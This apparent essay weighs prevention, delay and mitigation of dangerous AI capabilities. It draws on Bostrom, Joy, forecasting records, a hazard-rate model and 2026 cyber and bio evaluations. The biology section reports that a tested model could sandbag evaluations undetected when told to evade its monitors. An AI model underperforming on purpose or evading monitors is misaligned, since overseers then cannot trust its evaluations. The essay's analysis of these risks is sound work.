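# Mitigating dangerous AI capabilities versus counting on their never being built

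## The claim, the choice and which capabilities already exist

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable very large harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, or research that produces still stronger AI. A capability counts as built once a single working system anywhere has it, even if the developer never releases that system. Governments, charities and AI companies that want to limit the harm have to decide how to use limited money, staff and political influence. They can try to lower the chance that anyone ever builds the capability (prevention), make it arrive later (delay), or reduce the harm it does once it exists (mitigation). Mitigation includes alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), safeguards on the models themselves, and adaptation, meaning changes in the rest of society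 such as better-protected computer networks.

Many people think the choice is easier than it looks. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People tend to build whatever is technically feasible.
2. This AI capability is technically feasible.
3. So somebody will probably build it.
4. So a plan that relies on nobody building it is weak.
5. So mitigation deserves priority.

The first three lines are a forecast and the last two are advice. The forecast can be right and the advice still wrong, because nothing in the list shows that mitigation works. If mitigation works badly against a given system, a small chance that nobody builds that system may be the best protection available. Matthijs Maas applied this reasoning to advanced AI in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), arguing that the case for permanently containing the technology gets stronger as safe alignment looks less likely.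 He calls this restraint, meaning a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

### The conjecture behind the forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave the first line of the argument a precise form in *The Future of Humanity*, calling it the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

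Bostrom's reason is that researchers can usually reach a capability by more than one route. If funders neglect the direct route, researchers may get there by an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. On this view, funding decisions change when capabilities arrive and in what order, but not the end result. Bostrom offered the conjecture as a bolder version of the idea that people will eventually obtain most such capabilities, and he named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues.

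The condition concerns science as a whole, so it is still met if a treaty forbids one kind of AI system while other research continues. If the conjecture is true, such a treaty can only delay that system, because advances elsewhere keep making it cheaper to build. Anyone who believes a narrow ban could hold forever therefore has to reject the conjecture. That position is respectable, and Bostrom himself invites readers to look for exceptions, but those who hold it bear a burden of proof that those who say only that development might stop do not.

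Bostrom's conjecture does not specify when a capability will be developed or who will develop it. He leaves open whether anyone could end development efforts, noting only that a reader may accept the conjecture and still expect them to end. He adds that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

One looser version, in the EA Forum's short reference entry *Technological completion conjecture*, extends the hypothesis to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Without the words "important basic", a single trivial gadget that nobody ever makes would refute it. The qualifier matters for AI too. The ability to break into well-defended computers is plausibly important and basic in Bostrom's sense. A particular design of AI system is one way to achieve a capability, not a capability itself, and people might well never build it.

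### Three readings of "it will be built"

| Reading | What would support it | What it means for a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it eventually | A general view of technology, such as Bostrom's | Society will need mitigation at some point; delay may still be worth a great deal |
| Someone will build it soon | Evidence on current spending, cost and progress for that capability | Mitigation has to start now, and slow work may finish too late |
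| This actor will build it | That actor's plans, incentives and legal duties | Pressure on that actor can change the outcome, though others may go ahead |

Arguments often begin on one row and finish on another. A laboratory director who reasons that somebody will build a system eventually, so the laboratory may as well build it this year, has moved from the top row to the bottom one without evidence. The opposite mistake is to infer from one company's decision to hold back that its competitors will too, when that decision shows little about what they will do. Maas reports that many people doubt unilateral restraint for this reason, since less scrupulous developers might simply take the lead.

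Another position is that mitigation should go ahead regardless of when a capability is forecast to arrive. This applies to AI an argument that Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz made about nanotechnology, which Bostrom quotes. They wrote that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn, close attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replied that every item on their list depends on prediction. He argued that lessons from the past help only if they will apply to what comes next, and that nobody can identify a resilient institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand.

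How far each side is right depends on the kind of mitigation. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to adopt passkeys, keep tested backups and take unmaintainable old systems offline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he conceded that none of this advice was new. Such measures are worth adopting for their protection against ordinary criminals alone, so organisations don't need a forecast about AI to justify them. But people working on how to control a system that does not yet exist must guess what it will be like and roughly how long they have.

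### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, set out the best-known opposing view in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, 2000). He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because each could produce things that copy themselves, and he thought advances in computing could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030.

Joy first considered and rejected defence. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a protective nanotechnological "immune system" for the biosphere. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself. He saw the same difficulty with shields against robotics and genetic engineering. He thought these technologies were too powerful to defend against in the time available, and that building the defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only option he saw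 left was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His chief precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. The 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons extended that decision.

Critics responded within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on Extropy.org, dismissed Joy's ideas on relinquishment as unrealistic. Two decades later, Maas thought that Joy's picture of the risks was partly outdated but that the question was still neglected. He listed the usual grounds for pessimism, including military and commercial competition and the difficulty of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing a global ban. He then argued that the history of abandoned technologies makes this pessimism look excessive.

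Joy proposed specific measures rather than merely hoping that the machines would never arrive. He wrote that inspectors would need to verify compliance on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, and that companies would have to accept more transparency in exchange for new protection of their intellectual property. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if doing so harmed them personally. He did not believe it was already too late, but wrote that "we aren't trying yet".

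The fourth line of the argument above (a plan that relies on nobody building the capability is weak) is a good objection to merely hoping for non-development, the outcome in which nobody ever builds a feasible capability. Someone who only hopes spends nothing, changes nothing, and is unprotected if the capability is built. The objection is much weaker against actively trying to prevent development. Suppose a capability has a nine in ten chance of arriving when nobody resists it. A funder needs to know how far organised effort could lower that chance and how much it would cost, and the nine in ten figure doesn't show either.

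Joy held that a ban gets harder to verify as forbidden work gets harder to tell apart from legitimate work. By that standard, a ban on AI hacking would be hard to verify, since a model that finds flaws for people who repair software can find the same flaws for attackers.

### Cyber attack: already built

For hacking, the forecast has become a matter of record. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, rates its models on a scale called the Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is Critical. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company put its model GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity, the first model to receive the rating. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

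- It finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and writes working exploits for them (code that turns a flaw into an attack), with no human intervention.
- It devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI's evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's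 protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model two days after the designation.

A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion, though perhaps less than usual here, because a Critical rating obliges OpenAI to add safeguards before release. Outside testers found much the same improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate rose from its predecessor's 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. But neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite.

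The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has come closer to testing a real intrusion by having models break into simulated company networks called "ranges". In April 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small and weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, and the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

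AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of an attack as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

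AISI described the test's limits at length. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, for technical reasons, disabled one important Windows defence. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The range had no cloud services, which most real organisations depend on. Given these limits, Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the model could all improve on the result.

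OpenAI has since put more models at the same level. On 5 November it announced in *GPT-6 Cyber* a specialised model that only a small group of approved customers can use. In OpenAI's own tests on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, this model produced working attacks for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, both rated Critical. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in outside tests by Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

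AI that can break into a hardened network on its own already exists, so preventing its development is no longer an option. A funder who had set aside money for that purpose could instead spend it on keeping the capability in few hands, or on preventing the next level of capability, where models still fail. Bostrom's distinction between having a capability and using it now matters in practice, because people can still control access and use.

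### Biological weapons: partly built, and hard to measure

The evidence on biology is less clear. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, the level below Critical. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, including a variant with its biological safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as still highly capable, with mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct step up.

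OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to check what passes through. SecureBio's more worrying finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

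The biological results are hard to interpret for two reasons. Benchmarks measure a model's answers, while a weapon requires a person to carry out difficult laboratory work, so a high score can overstate the danger. Scores might also understate the danger, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident of it, partly because of this second problem. When OpenAI's researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection. OpenAI saw this mainly when it had instructed the model to evade, so the finding doesn't show that the model usually behaves this way. It does make a flat set of scores less reassuring.

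Models with substantial biological knowledge already exist, but nobody has shown publicly that one can take an untrained person all the way to a weapon. So there is still some dangerous biological capability to prevent, though less than there was a few years ago.

### Automated AI research: under way, with the loop still open

AI systems that help build better AI systems matter beyond their direct effects because they could make every other capability arrive sooner. OpenAI rates this capability as "AI self-improvement", and thezvi quotes its statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally to reach the High level. GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach that level. The statement covers only externally deployed models, so an unreleased model may have reached High earlier, in which case the capability already existed before Astra's release.

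High is again not the top of the scale. A model with this rating can help improve AI systems, but may not be able to produce its own successor without people. In response to the rating, OpenAI took two precautions before expanding its staff's use of the model. It improved the isolation of its research environments and created Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Thezvi credited the company for admitting the rating openly, but did not expect the precautions to be enough when they mattered most.

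AI that assists AI research exists, but no one has demonstrated AI that carries out the whole research cycle alone. The line between the two is harder to police than a line between two weapons, because there is no obvious moment when assistance becomes automation. A company could cross it through a series of ordinary product improvements.

### Superintelligence: not built

Nobody has built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It is the only capability considered here that people could still choose not to develop at all. Joy's doubts about shields also apply most strongly to it, since any defence would have to hold against something better at planning than the defence's designers. The case for prevention is therefore strongest where the capability is furthest from existing. For hacking, the useful work has already shifted to access,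 repair and defence.

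## Estimating whether a feasible capability will be built

The forecast that somebody will build a capability still needs an argument if nobody has built it yet. People who make this forecast usually cite competition between states and companies, the way several inventors tend to reach the same idea at once, falling costs, or the growing number of groups that could do the work. These pressures are real, but they support different parts of the forecast and fail in different circumstances.

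### Competition

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed the argument from competition in his doctoral thesis and a resulting paper, and later discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He wanted to explain why technology follows such regular paths over long periods when people seem to make every decision. Scholars who study whole centuries find trends that nobody seems to control, while those who study individual inventions find people making choices. Early bicycle makers, for instance, had competing visions, and nothing obliged them to settle on the modern design.

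Dafoe thinks both groups are right at their own scale. A society can ignore a new technology for as long as its rivals do. Once one society uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that society. Critics of determinism had argued that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

His main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers let gunmaking die out for roughly two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853. He also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on Britain, which kept small local electricity systems that arguably suited its ideas about local democracy. By around the Second World War, these had become too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid.

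In both cases the technology already existed somewhere else. Competition explains well why a holdout adopts what its rivals have, but until the first working system appears, no rival has an advantage to respond to. Competition can bring about the first system only if a government or company pays for the work because it fears what will happen if someone else finishes first. Dafoe allows for this. He says people model the contest in advance and act on the result, much as they test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a plane and watching it crash.

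Competitive pressure to build a capability weakens if the competitors think it would not help its owner. A superintelligence that its developer could not control would give that developer no advantage, so a government convinced that it could not keep control would have no competitive reason to build one, while a government that expected to keep control would have a very strong reason. The forecast therefore depends partly on how people judge the alignment problem, and they could judge it wrongly.

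Competition also weakens where a society is protected from its rivals. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could maintain its policy because it was an island. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but added that the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics in almost every country. Even where competition eventually ends such restraint, it can take a long time. Japan's two centuries without guns count as a failure over the timescale Dafoe considers, but would be an enormous success over the period a funder budgets for.

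### Independent discovery

In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours, according to an article by Brian Potter excerpted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Cases like this suggest that when one inventor gives up, another will complete the invention. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases. At least six men claimed to have independently put electric motors on rails, which led Ogburn and Thomas to ask, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

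Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In 1961, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples (made independently by more than one person), so a discovery made only once needs explaining. The legal scholar Mark Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that in surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, two or more teams had reached almost every one at nearly the same time.

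Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of examples show only that duplication is possible. To learn how common it is, researchers have to count the discoveries that had one discoverer as well. Clancy gathers several attempts:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%.
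- Structural biologists deposit their protein models confidentially before they publish, so duplicated work leaves a trace. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
- The US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, a period in which inventors filed millions of successful applications. That is about 0.02%, even if every dispute was a true case of simultaneous invention.

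Clancy then considers an average idea that its first discoverer drops. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody has published it 20 years later, so "somebody else would have done it" is more likely false than true over that period.

Dangerous AI capabilities are more important than the average idea, however, and important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, which would leave only a 12% chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years. He did not measure the 10%, but important ideas do seem more likely to be rediscovered than average ones. He concludes that losing any particular discoverer would change the details of science and technology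 but not their main lines. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), an analysis of more than 40 million journal articles, supports Merton's view more strongly. It treats two papers as the same discovery if they independently displace the same earlier reference in later citations, which is a looser test than finding the same result.

The Cold War offers a check on this, because it split mathematics into two large communities with limited contact. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Able people can evidently leave a reachable result alone for decades if their colleagues are interested in something else.

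Independent discovery is least reliable when nobody foresees that an idea will matter, or when the discovery depends on an accident, which Lemley says is often how true one-off inventions arise. Neither condition offers much reassurance about AI research automation or superintelligence, since well-funded companies are openly pursuing both. But the argument from independent discovery has two weaknesses that do apply to AI. Merton's second condition is attention, and a law can reduce the number of people working on a problem even if it can't remove existing knowledge. Also, most of this evidence concerns ideas, which take few resources to come up with again, whereas a second team with the same idea for an AI system may not have the computers to try it.

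### Falling cost and more actors

Computation is the most obvious cost that matters for AI. In the interview, Dafoe observed that some basic insights about training neural networks came much earlier than their practical effect, apparently because they had to wait for cheap computation. He also argued that if nobody had found those insights by the time computation became cheap, any PhD student could have experimented, and one of them would probably have found the method. On this view, a breakthrough can't come before the computers it needs are affordable, and it is unlikely to come long after.

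Suppose a project costs $1 billion today, which only a few companies and governments can afford, and its cost halves every two years. In 20 years it will cost about $1 million, which many thousands of firms and some individuals could pay. A ban that has to bind only a few organisations today would then have to bind all of those firms and individuals.

Costs keep falling only while people keep buying and improving the inputs, so the trend weakens if demand falls or if a government controls an input that has no substitute. The example also concerns a fixed level of capability. Last year's system can get cheaper while the current best system gets more expensive, and a capability that always needs the largest systems will remain available to only a few. A low price also doesn't make people want a capability. The economist John Kay, looking back at forecasts from the 1960s, remarked that automated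 grocery and department stores were technically feasible but people did not want them.

Richard Albright (2002) writes in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that as innovation gets cheaper, more people learn the field and contribute to it, and their contributions keep the trend going. More contributors make it more likely that at least one will succeed, and that at least one will think the danger is exaggerated.

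The number of actors able to build a capability overstates the pressure to build it if most of them don't want to, or if they all depend on the same suppliers. If a hundred laboratories rent their computers from three companies, for example, their chances of building it are not independent, because those three companies could stop them all by refusing to rent.

### The arithmetic of "eventually"

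These pressures act together on one quantity, the chance that somebody builds the capability in a given year, provided that nobody has built it before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. If the chance is a constant h, the chance of getting through one year without the capability is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. So the chance that somebody builds it within T years is

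1 − (1 − h)^T.

A small yearly chance that a capability will be built adds up over decades. If the chance is 2% every year, the chance that it is built is 64% within 50 years and 87% within 100. If five actors each have an independent 2% chance every year, the chance that at least one of them builds it within 50 years is over 99%.

If the rate falls over time, the capability may never be built. Suppose the rate starts at 2% and declines continuously by 5% a year, which halves it about every 14 years. The rate summed over all future time is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, so the chance that anyone ever builds the capability is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The table compares this with other cases. None of the rates is an estimate for a real AI system.

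| Assumed yearly rate | Built within 50 years | Built within 100 years | Ever built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 39% | 63% | Certain |
| 2%, constant | 64% | 87% | Certain |
| Five independent actors, 2% each, constant | Over 99% | Over 99% | Certain |
| 2%, declining by 1% a year | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| 2%, declining by 5% a year | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Five independent actors, 2% each, declining by 5% a year | 84% | 86% | 86% |

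The claim that the capability will eventually be built depends on the constant rates in the first three rows. Any rate that stays above some fixed positive minimum, however low, makes the capability certain to be built eventually. Bostrom's completion conjecture in effect assumes that general progress keeps the rate from falling towards zero. Someone who thinks people could leave a capability unbuilt forever has to claim that the rate falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over all future years to stay finite.

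That is a strong claim when there are many actors. With five, a decline of 5% a year still leaves an 86% chance that at least one builds the capability. To lower that to 33%, each actor's rate would have to fall by 25% a year, halving roughly every three years. These figures also assume that the actors' chances are independent. If the same technical obstacle or treaty determines whether any of the five succeeds, they count as a single actor, and the chance after 50 years at a constant rate drops from over 99% to 64%. Real groups of competitors lie somewhere between these cases, though a race can put them outside the range because each one's progress makes the others try harder.

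In the same model, one actor's withdrawal delays the capability by roughly two and a half years but doesn't change the long-run outcome. With five independent actors, each at a constant 2% a year, the average wait is about 10 years, and with four it is about 13. The delay could be very valuable if safety researchers use it well.

Certainty in the long run can also matter less than it seems. Suppose a treaty cuts the rate to 0.2% a year and the rate never falls further. Somebody will build the capability eventually, but the chance that it has been built takes nearly 350 years to reach one half, and the risk over the next 30 years is about 6%. Halving a constant rate from 2% to 1% leaves the last column of the table unchanged but cuts the 50-year risk from 64% to 39%.

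Rates can fall without anyone intending it. Clancy notes that a missed discovery might become more likely as researchers fill in the knowledge around it, or less likely as science moves on to other things. A valuable AI capability probably won't fade from attention, so institutions such as laws, treaties, professional norms and control over inputs would have to lower the rate. But institutions can fail too. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only a 37% chance of surviving a century, and once it collapses the old pressures return, perhaps with cheaper computers. The rate keeps falling only if the ban gets stronger over time, for example because the skills disappear or because people find a safer substitute and lose interest. Optimists and pessimists about non-development use the same formula and disagree mainly about whether institutions can keep the rate falling.

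### How well forecasters have done

Lists of past forecasts provide a rough test of how often technologies that look feasible get built. The best known comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to grade each prediction independently on a five-point scale. Grades 1 and 2 were for predictions that had come true, 3 meant "Not Yet", and 4 and 5 were for predictions that were wrong or baffling. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

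*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016), a later assessment for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, found that about 45% of the forecasts passed. If the yearly chance had been constant, 45% over 33 years would mean about 1.8% a year. That is close to the 2% in the worked example, though partly by luck, because the average combines very different technologies. The easy and popular ones arrive first, so those still missing after 33 years are generally harder to build or less wanted, and their yearly chance from then on is probably lower.

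Accuracy varied a good deal by field. Of the four forecasts with the best grades, three concerned computers or communications: cheap high-capacity communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The fourth was a broad prediction about uses for lasers. The four worst were short-term human hibernation, long-term human hibernation, cheap and effective ground-based missile defence, and nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining. Kay likewise wrote that someone who had projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have expected too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. AI belongs to the field where forecasters did best, so the overall 45% may be too low a starting point for it.

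The predictions also failed for different reasons. Nobody knew how to make a person hibernate for months, whereas nuclear explosives existed in 1967 and could move earth. Counting both as misses helps a forecaster judge how reliable predictions are, but not how often people decline to use a capability they have.

Muehlhauser was more interested in how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, on which they would accept even bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to about 83%, so Muehlhauser inferred that they had given each of the 100 innovations on the main list a higher probability than that. If so, they were right about half as often as they expected. Untrained people do better on general knowledge questions, where they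 tend to be right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Muehlhauser cautioned that many forecasts were vague, and that the difficulty of the list is unknown because nobody asked other experts to judge it in 1967.

When an expert confidently predicts that a capability will exist by a certain year, a funder should discount that confidence, especially if the forecast depends on progress outside computing. The forecasting record is much weaker evidence about whether the capability will ever exist, since some of Kahn and Wiener's misses may be innovations that are just late. Experts also don't always expect too much too soon, as AISI's staff found with Zero Energy.

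### What the record leaves out

Most people judge what gets built by looking at the technologies around them, a sample badly skewed toward those that were built. Finished technologies have users, museums and histories, while an abandoned one may leave only a patent or a closed file, and an idea that nobody pursued leaves no record. If people build 60 of 100 feasible technologies, and historians remember all 60 but only 4 of the other 40, an observer will conclude that people build 94% of what is feasible.

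Ogburn and Thomas's list has the same limitation, because it could only include inventions that at least one person had made. A simple model of how many might be missing assumes that the number of independent discoverers of each possible idea follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, unconnected events. If 3% of recorded discoveries have two or more discoverers, the average idea has about 0.06 discoverers, and 94% of possible ideas have none. If half of recorded discoveries have two or more, 28% of possible ideas still go undiscovered. The model is too crude to yield real estimates, since it gives every idea the same chance of discovery, and *Is Science Inevitable?* finds that multiple discoveries follow a long-tailed pattern that doesn't fit it. But the range from 28% to 94% shows that we can learn little from recorded discoveries about how many ideas were missed.

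Believers in inevitability can protect their claim from this problem in a way that makes it uninformative. If a critic names a technology that nobody has built, the believer may reply that it must have been harder than it looked, or that it will be built eventually. Either reply could be correct. But if the believer accepts only a working example as proof of feasibility, no unbuilt technology can count against the claim, and it becomes true by definition.

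To avoid this, both sides need to agree in advance on a deadline and on what would show that a technology is feasible, such as a small working version, a demonstration of every component, or a costed design that specialists accept. Without a deadline, Albright's panel could have graded most of Kahn and Wiener's failed forecasts "Not Yet" indefinitely. Their list had one, so forecasts with that grade did not pass.

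Under an agreed standard, anyone who credits an unbuilt technology to restraint also has to show that people knew they could build it and had some reason to want it. The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, would have passed the component test for decades before anyone built one. As Potter describes in another article that (Roughly) Daily excerpts, the historian Joan Bromberg found that its scientific and technical ingredients were in place all that time, but nobody built a maser because nobody had thought of combining them until the physicist Charles Townes did.

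## What the record of technologies left unbuilt shows

Two collections cover most of the evidence on technologies that people could have built but chose not to. Matthijs Maas briefly surveyed many candidates, and the research group AI Impacts studied three at length.

### Maas's survey

Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog includes some technologies that were delayed for a very long time. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, which speeds up a loom, in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Early money and attention in AI went to the symbolic approach, which may have delayed work on its rival, neural networks, by decades.

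Few of these delays had anything to do with danger. The flying shuttle and the maser came late because nobody had thought of them. The sawmills suggest that doubt about the law can keep investors away even when no law exists. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the weak batteries of the time explain much of the decline.

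His list of deliberate abandonments is more relevant. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear weapon with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a lasting arsenal.

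Some entries on this list show only that one project stopped. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, but others kept working on AI. The United States also dropped its plans for a cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet engine, but Russia later worked on nuclear-powered cruise missiles and announced a successful long-range test in October 2025.

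Motives are hard to establish too. Maas found that governments often stopped because a project looked unworkable, expensive or redundant, or because officials were fighting among themselves. He found real concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases." He still thinks the record is better than self-interest alone would predict, and better than people expected at the time.

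### Three temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases with a clearer motive, in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly affect others. Jeffrey Heninger wrote its three case studies.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, with a worldwide benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country had tried this form of geoengineering by March 2023. Before 2006, a taboo discouraged scientists from publishing on it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared a year. Most climate scientists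 remained opposed, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against proposed experiments. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments after 2010 and completed neither. Large countries seem unwilling to use the technology without such experiments, so blocking the research has also prevented its use.

Some countries resisted the temptation of nuclear power, and others did not. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build, mainly because regulators kept tightening the safety rules. AI Impacts estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power under less costly regulation would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year. If the new reactors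 replaced natural gas instead, they would save only marginally on direct costs and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

Germany and Italy made explicit political decisions against nuclear power. Closing half of Germany's reactors added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while avoiding waste and accident risk worth about $0.2 billion a year. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after Fukushima, when 94% of voters rejected new reactors. A pro-nuclear Italian government estimated that the first decision cost more than €50 billion.

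The third study concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion, and between 20,000 and 110,000 lives depending on how they are counted. The review boards that approve medical research held the trials back. Their members face criticism if they approve a study that goes wrong, but get little credit for one that succeeds. Researchers eventually ran one COVID-19 challenge trial, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

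The two-month figure is probably too generous. It assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, about four months after the scale of the pandemic became clear, but according to the same study, preparation takes at least eight months even when people hurry. Heninger also calls this temptation only partly resisted, because review boards have approved challenge trials for dozens of other diseases.

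### Weapons that a few states built

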